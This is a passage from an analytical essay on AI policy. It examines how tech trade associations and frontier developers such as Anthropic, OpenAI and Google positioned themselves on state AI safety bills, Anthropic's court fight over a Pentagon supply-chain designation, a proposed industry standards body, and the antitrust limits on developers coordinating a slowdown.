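David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, offered a harsher explanation in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging startups, Gizmodo reported. The argument is that compliance costs hurt small companies more than large ones, so an established developer can benefit from a law that costs it money if the law hurts its competitors more.

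Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. This is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10% for a startup that earns $20 million. The larger developer might gladly pay if the audit kept the startup out of the market.

Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The startup in the example above wouldn't have to pay for an audit, since SB 315 uses the same threshold.

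This is a strong reply to the claim about startups, though the exemption in SB 53 is less complete than Amodei suggested. A smaller developer that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations still has to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but few startups can afford to train models that large.

Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and small companies, raised two further objections to SB 315. He said that smaller companies that adapt large models might fall within the definition of a frontier developer, and that $500 million in revenue will seem like less as the industry grows. But a company with that much revenue can probably afford an auditor. His point about adapted models is more serious, but it is a reason to clarify the definition and doesn't show that the law's supporters want to harm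 startups.

Even with the revenue threshold, critics could still argue that the law is meant to hurt other large developers. Anthropic has said that SB 53 formalizes practices it already follows, so the law should cost it less than it costs a large competitor with weaker safety procedures. Anthropic describes this as creating a level playing field. Preventing competitors from saving money on safety will raise their costs whether the law's supporters care about safety, market share or both.

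The associations have disagreed about how the laws treat small companies. Bos argued that SB 315 would harm startups disproportionately, but TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber complained in a joint letter that SB 53 exempted small developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek to argue that a small company can also build a dangerous model. Newsom's experts had made a similar point, so the concern was legitimate. But extending the law to startups would also have created many new opponents.

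### Which explanations fit

If companies use associations to avoid blame, we would expect them to stay silent on popular bills and leave the opposition to their associations. Google and Meta did this on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Google, Meta and OpenAI openly opposed SB 1047, and Google and OpenAI openly opposed the Massachusetts bill. In the poll that Anthropic paid for, 65% of Massachusetts residents were more concerned about AI's dangers and 16% were more excited about its benefits (State House News Service, *Poll*, 2026). Even allowing for the sponsor, opposing safety rules there was probably not popular. OpenAI's support for a liability shield in Illinois must have been even harder to explain to the public.

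Companies may let their associations take the blame for opposing a bill only when they have little to lose from it. SB 1047 and the Massachusetts bill were among the most demanding of the six, and companies fought them in their own names. Legislators made SB 53 much milder before it passed, removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. A large developer could leave such a bill to its associations. The RAISE Act fits this explanation less well, because the version the legislature passed in 2025 had penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, yet Google and Meta said nothing in their own names.

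A laggard veto would explain why no association on the list supported any of these bills. If there was such a veto, the objections should focus on the requirements that the least prepared members would find hardest to meet. The joint letter's requests for a 60-day correction period and more flexible deadlines fit this well. The veto would also explain why TechNet didn't support SB 315, but not why it spoke against the audits. Two of the few members the law would cover supported them, so under a norm of near-unanimity TechNet should have said nothing.

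TechNet may have been following a standing policy instead. In 2025 its chief executive, Linda Moore, applauded a Senate deal to pause state laws on AI model development, according to TechNet. Staff who already have a general position against separate state rules may not ask members about each new bill. Most members also have little reason to object, since they probably don't train frontier models. One example is Rover, a pet-care marketplace whose membership TechNet announced alongside Anthropic's.

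If the largest members control trade associations, TechNet and CCIA should follow companies such as Google when members disagree. The joint letter's complaint about exempting small developers sounds more like one a large company would make than one a startup would. But Google's own view of SB 53 and SB 315 isn't public, and it would be circular to infer that view from TechNet's letters and then cite the same letters as evidence that TechNet follows Google.

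Massachusetts could be a better test, because Google and OpenAI are publicly on one side and Anthropic is on the other. However, no association letter on the 2026 text has come to light. At a hearing on earlier, different AI bills, Chamber of Progress and a local technology council asked legislators to align state rules with federal ones, according to a summary by Citizen Portal.

Companies may also sincerely want one federal rule. If so, they can be expected to support a strong federal law, accept state laws that match one another, and oppose those that don't. OpenAI's recent behaviour mostly fits this pattern. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said SB 315 and the laws in California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of federal action (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*). Donnie Fowler,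 who leads its state policy work, said of the Massachusetts bill that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion."

But SB 315 also differed from the other two laws, because neither required audits. Kudon complained that it broke an understanding that the first three states would use the same framework. OpenAI supported it anyway, so uniformity can't be its only concern. Fowler also objected to what the Massachusetts evaluations would involve, comparing an Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and a Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. OpenAI warned that such frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI could make the same objection to a federal law that required them.

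Anthropic also says it would prefer a federal law, but it lobbied against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, as Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported. These positions are compatible because the moratorium came with no federal rules. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill shows it will accept differences between states if they make the rules stricter. OpenAI seems more willing to accept less strict rules if they are consistent across states. Each company's preference also suits its reputation.

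The associations' preference for federal rules is harder to judge. TechNet has asked for a national framework, but most of its objections to SB 53 and SB 315 would also apply to a similar federal law. Trade secrets would be just as sensitive in a report to a federal agency, and qualified auditors would be just as scarce. If Congress takes up a bill with the same disclosure and audit requirements, associations that mainly object to a patchwork of state laws should support it, or at least ask for far fewer changes than they did in California and Illinois.

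## Whether a safety-focused developer can dissent credibly from inside

Anthropic left ITI over the chip bills, but it has also joined TechNet, which objected to parts of two state safety laws that Anthropic supported. OpenAI belongs to TechNet too, and testified for one of those laws. A sceptic would give neither company much credit for disagreeing, and might argue as follows:

1. A member's dues and name strengthen its association's lobbying, including lobbying that the member says it opposes.
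2. Disagreeing in public costs the member very little.
3. An outsider therefore shouldn't treat a paying member's dissent as evidence of its priorities.

The sceptic needn't think the member is lying, because a developer could sincerely want a safety bill to pass and still care more about what it gets from the association.

### What one member adds

One member's money probably adds little to an association's lobbying. ITI's 2021 revenue of $20.5 million averaged about $256,000 for each of its roughly 80 members, or 1.25% of the total. If an association of that size spent $400,000 fighting a safety bill, an average member's share would be $5,000. If that member also spent $1 million of its own money lobbying for the bill, it would have spent 200 times as much supporting the bill as opposing it.

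The largest members may pay several times the average dues, and dues also fund the permanent staff who make later lobbying campaigns cheaper. But losing one member's dues is unlikely to make an association drop its opposition to a bill. Sending a letter costs almost nothing, so staff would cut a larger expense first, such as a conference.

A member's name is probably worth more to an association than its dues. An association that lobbies on frontier AI needs frontier developers among its members, because legislators have little reason to consult members such as a pet-care marketplace about model testing. TechNet (2026) joined three other associations in a court brief supporting Anthropic and called the group "a broad coalition representing the entire technology sector". Such claims are easier to believe when members stay silent than when one openly disagrees, especially if a bill covers only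 a handful of companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, the Illinois audit law, though they would have to undergo the audits that TechNet criticized. After that, legislators could hardly have thought that TechNet spoke for all the companies concerned, but they might have passed the bill without their testimony. A dissenter can do more damage to an association's claims by staying than by leaving, because its departure makes the remaining members look united.

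The first premise is therefore true of a silent member, but much weaker for one that objects loudly while legislators are still deciding.

### What dissent costs

The associations don't seem to have punished Anthropic for disagreeing with them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 despite TechNet's objections, and the following March TechNet was defending the company in court. This supports the sceptic, because a company risks little by dissenting if nobody penalizes it.

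Supporting a bill can cost a developer whatever it must spend to comply with the resulting law. Suppose compliance would cost a developer $10 million, and its endorsement makes the law 5 percentage points more likely to pass. The endorsement then has an expected cost of $500,000, which a developer that only wanted good publicity might not pay. If compliance would cost only $200,000 because the developer already does most of what the law requires, the expected cost falls to $10,000, which almost any developer would pay for a day of favourable headlines.

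Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, since it said that the law formalized what it already did. It probably gave up more by supporting the Massachusetts bill, which includes frequent outside evaluations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for annual audits in Illinois falls somewhere in between.

A dissenter can also make enemies outside its association, such as David Sacks, who attacked Anthropic over state regulation.

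A developer that pays dues to a trade association can still dissent credibly when its dissent makes a costly rule more likely to pass. Sceptics are right to doubt statements that cost the developer nothing and don't affect a bill's chances.

### What a member gets by staying

A company that leaves an association stops seeing its drafts. It may learn about a letter only when the legislator does, too late to change it. Members also hear what other companies will accept, which helps a developer that wants to negotiate a compromise.

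Associations work on many issues besides safety. In September 2026, CCIA asked the Department of Homeland Security to withdraw a proposed $103,265 fee on petitions for H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreign workers. A developer that disagrees with an association about audits may still want its help on visas, tax or copyright.

This is a reasonable case for staying, and the former sustainability officers whom Meager interviewed described a similar bargain over climate policy. But a developer that keeps quiet about a safety bill to preserve an ally on visas is ranking safety below visas, at least for the moment, unlike one that stays and keeps objecting.

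An association may also protect a member in trouble, as several seemed to do for Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon case

Anthropic let the Department of War use its model, Claude, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

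On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About 90 minutes later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation made under the narrower law in a federal district court in California. It also sued in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, because Congress had given that court sole power to review decisions under the other law, a 2018 statute.

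TechNet, CCIA, ITI and SIIA filed briefs for Anthropic in both courts. Three of the four trade associations had opposed or tried to weaken measures Anthropic supported. TechNet and CCIA had asked for changes to SB 53, and ITI was arguing against the Chip Security Act in March, the same month it signed the first brief.

The associations gave their reasons in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Many of their members sell the government products that use Claude, so these companies had to work out whether the designation affected those products and might have to redesign them. The associations also argued that companies would hesitate to sell to the government if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a national security finding. They added that they are often involved in free-speech cases of their own, including some on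 age verification and algorithmic feeds.

According to the brief, only the associations, their members and their lawyers paid for it, so Anthropic's TechNet dues could have covered a little of the cost.

Judge Rita Lin in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26 and cited the associations' brief in her ruling, according to *Tech Industry Encouraged by California Federal Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Wham, 2026). On August 27 she set aside the designation under the narrower law. She found that it was arbitrary and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for expression the First Amendment protects. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

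The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

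Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a company can be a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so it could stop the model from doing something the military needed. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering subversion and deception, and thought it shouldn't apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product.

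Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the rulings differ on whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

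The department's supporters also have a serious argument. A company is free to criticize the government and turn down its business, but the military needs to know that a tool it relies on will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticized Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The associations' support was useful to Anthropic because it let the California judge hear about the harm from companies other than the one suing. But Anthropic might have received the same support without paying dues. CCIA signed the briefs, although there is no evidence that Anthropic is a member. Chamber of Progress joined a separate brief, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. The associations were largely protecting their own members' contracts, and would have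 wanted to do so whoever the target was. Companies can benefit from this kind of protection without being members, so it is a weak reason to stay in an association.

The dispute is stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than an endorsement of a bill is. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It may not have expected such a severe response when it refused Hegseth's terms, but it then went to court rather than accept them. This shows how much it values its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though not what it would give up to get a law on model testing.

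### Ways to act on a disagreement

A developer that disagrees with its association can do more than complain or leave.

| Option | Cost to the developer | Visibility | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | None | Staff may take it as consent |
| Published dissent | Low, unless it helps pass a costly rule | High if it comes during the debate | Weakens the association's claim to speak for the industry |
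| Withheld dues | Lost services and influence | Low unless the company announces it | Small loss to the association's budget |
| Separate association | Staff, time and the need to find partners | High at launch | Gives legislators a rival industry view |
| Spending against the association's position | Potentially millions of dollars | High if the company discloses it | Can far outweigh the company's dues |

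A member could try to withhold only the share of its dues that pays for lobbying, which associations generally report to members for tax purposes. But the association's staff would probably treat a partial payment as nonpayment.

In November 2026, FedEx, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer and three other large companies launched a separate group, America's AI Deployer Council, to represent businesses that use AI, according to Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*. They complained that policymakers had left them out of the conversation. One of their concerns is that developers must report incidents to regulators but needn't tell the businesses using their models. General Motors already had an association, since it had been on the Business Roundtable's board in 2024, but it apparently wanted one with a narrower purpose.

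A safety-focused developer would find it harder to find allies among its peers, since only a few companies train frontier models and most of them have opposed some of the bills that Anthropic supports. It could join with customers or insurers instead, but then legislators would not be hearing from the companies that a safety law would regulate.

### Anthropic's political spending

Anthropic has put far more money into politics than it is likely to pay in dues. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The $40 million total is nearly twice ITI's 2021 revenue and more than 150 times ITI's average revenue per member.

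Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Together, he and five employees gave more than $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. These donations were personal, like Greg Brockman's to Leading the Future, so they are weaker evidence of the company's priorities.

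Anthropic also plans to advise presidential candidates in both parties on AI policy, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*.

This spending is evidence against much of the sceptic's first premise. Even if TechNet spends a few thousand dollars of Anthropic's dues opposing a safety bill, Anthropic's political money still goes overwhelmingly to the other side. Anthropic also disclosed the donations itself.

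The sacrifice is harder to judge. The $40 million is small beside the $10 billion that Nvidia said it might invest in Anthropic. Anthropic could also benefit if new rules cost it less than they cost its competitors, or if its reputation for safety attracts cautious customers. A candidate who wins with help from Public First Action may listen to Anthropic on copyright and military contracts as well as safety.

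But Leading the Future's main committee had raised nearly twice as much by the end of June. A company that sincerely wanted regulation could reasonably conclude it had to spend heavily to compete. OpenAI says it gives nothing to such committees, so outsiders can't apply the same test to it.

### A standards body run by developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed a new organization to set safety standards. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to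 create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of their planned AI standards body. A draft White House order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The three companies then planned to go ahead without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027 but had not set out its enforcement powers.

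The plans include standards for reporting incidents, support for outside testing before release, and a system for certifying auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The organizers did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His concern is reasonable, because companies that write the standards could choose ones that suit their own models and burden everyone else's. Joining a standards body is a credible signal mainly if the body can enforce its standards. A developer gives up little by joining a body that can only publish advice, but a good deal if the body can delay the developer's releases.

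The standards body could also test the associations' sincerity. If it certifies competent auditors, the objection by NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet to the Illinois audits becomes much weaker. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then be in a good position to ask TechNet to drop it.

### The antitrust limit

Developers can't simply promise one another to be careful, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company can usually decide on its own to delay a product, but it may break the law if it agrees with competitors to delay theirs too.

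A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect developers from antitrust law when they make agreements with each other. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Developers could more easily defend an agreement on how to test for a dangerous ability, since it needn't limit what anyone sells. An agreement on how fast to develop models carries much more legal risk.

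Antitrust law protects joint lobbying far more than private agreements between competitors. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally let competitors campaign together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory slowdown that they might not be allowed to arrange privately.

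On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to coordinate on slowing AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Later that month, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

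The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their case probably depends on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. The executives may have endorsed an idea without committing their companies to anything.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in the essay, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work on safety. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

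Antitrust law gives a developer a legitimate reason not to make joint promises, and also an excuse for doing nothing. Employees of several leading developers acknowledged in July that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. But a developer can accept an outside audit or support a law without its competitors' permission, so antitrust doesn't explain a failure to do either.

### Checks for any developer

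Outsiders can't observe a developer's priorities directly, but they can check its dissent in five ways.

| Is the dissent... | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Supporting "responsible regulation" | Naming the bill and the disputed provision |
| Timely? | Praising a law after it passes | Taking a position while legislators can still change it |
| On the record? | Anonymous remarks to a reporter | A signed letter or public testimony |
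| Costly? | Endorsing rules the developer already follows | Accepting a rule that could delay its own models |
| Consistent against its own interest? | Supporting limits on other companies | Supporting similar limits on itself |

Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, but only after the bill had passed, so the remark fails the timing test. OpenAI's testimony for SB 315 was specific, timely and on the record, and the law will require OpenAI to pay for audits. The same tests can show that opposition is sincere. Google and OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts bill in their own names, which is better evidence of what they want than a TechNet letter would be.

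Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill passes the first three checks and probably the fourth. The company's record on the fifth is more mixed. The federal draft it circulated in October would have required court approval before the government could block one of its models, and it supported chip controls that mainly restrict other companies. But it also refused the Pentagon's terms, against its immediate commercial interest.

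*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they want federal rules. The proposals will test whether OpenAI would accept federal rules that leave stronger state laws in place, and whether Anthropic would accept a regulator that can stop a release without first going to court.
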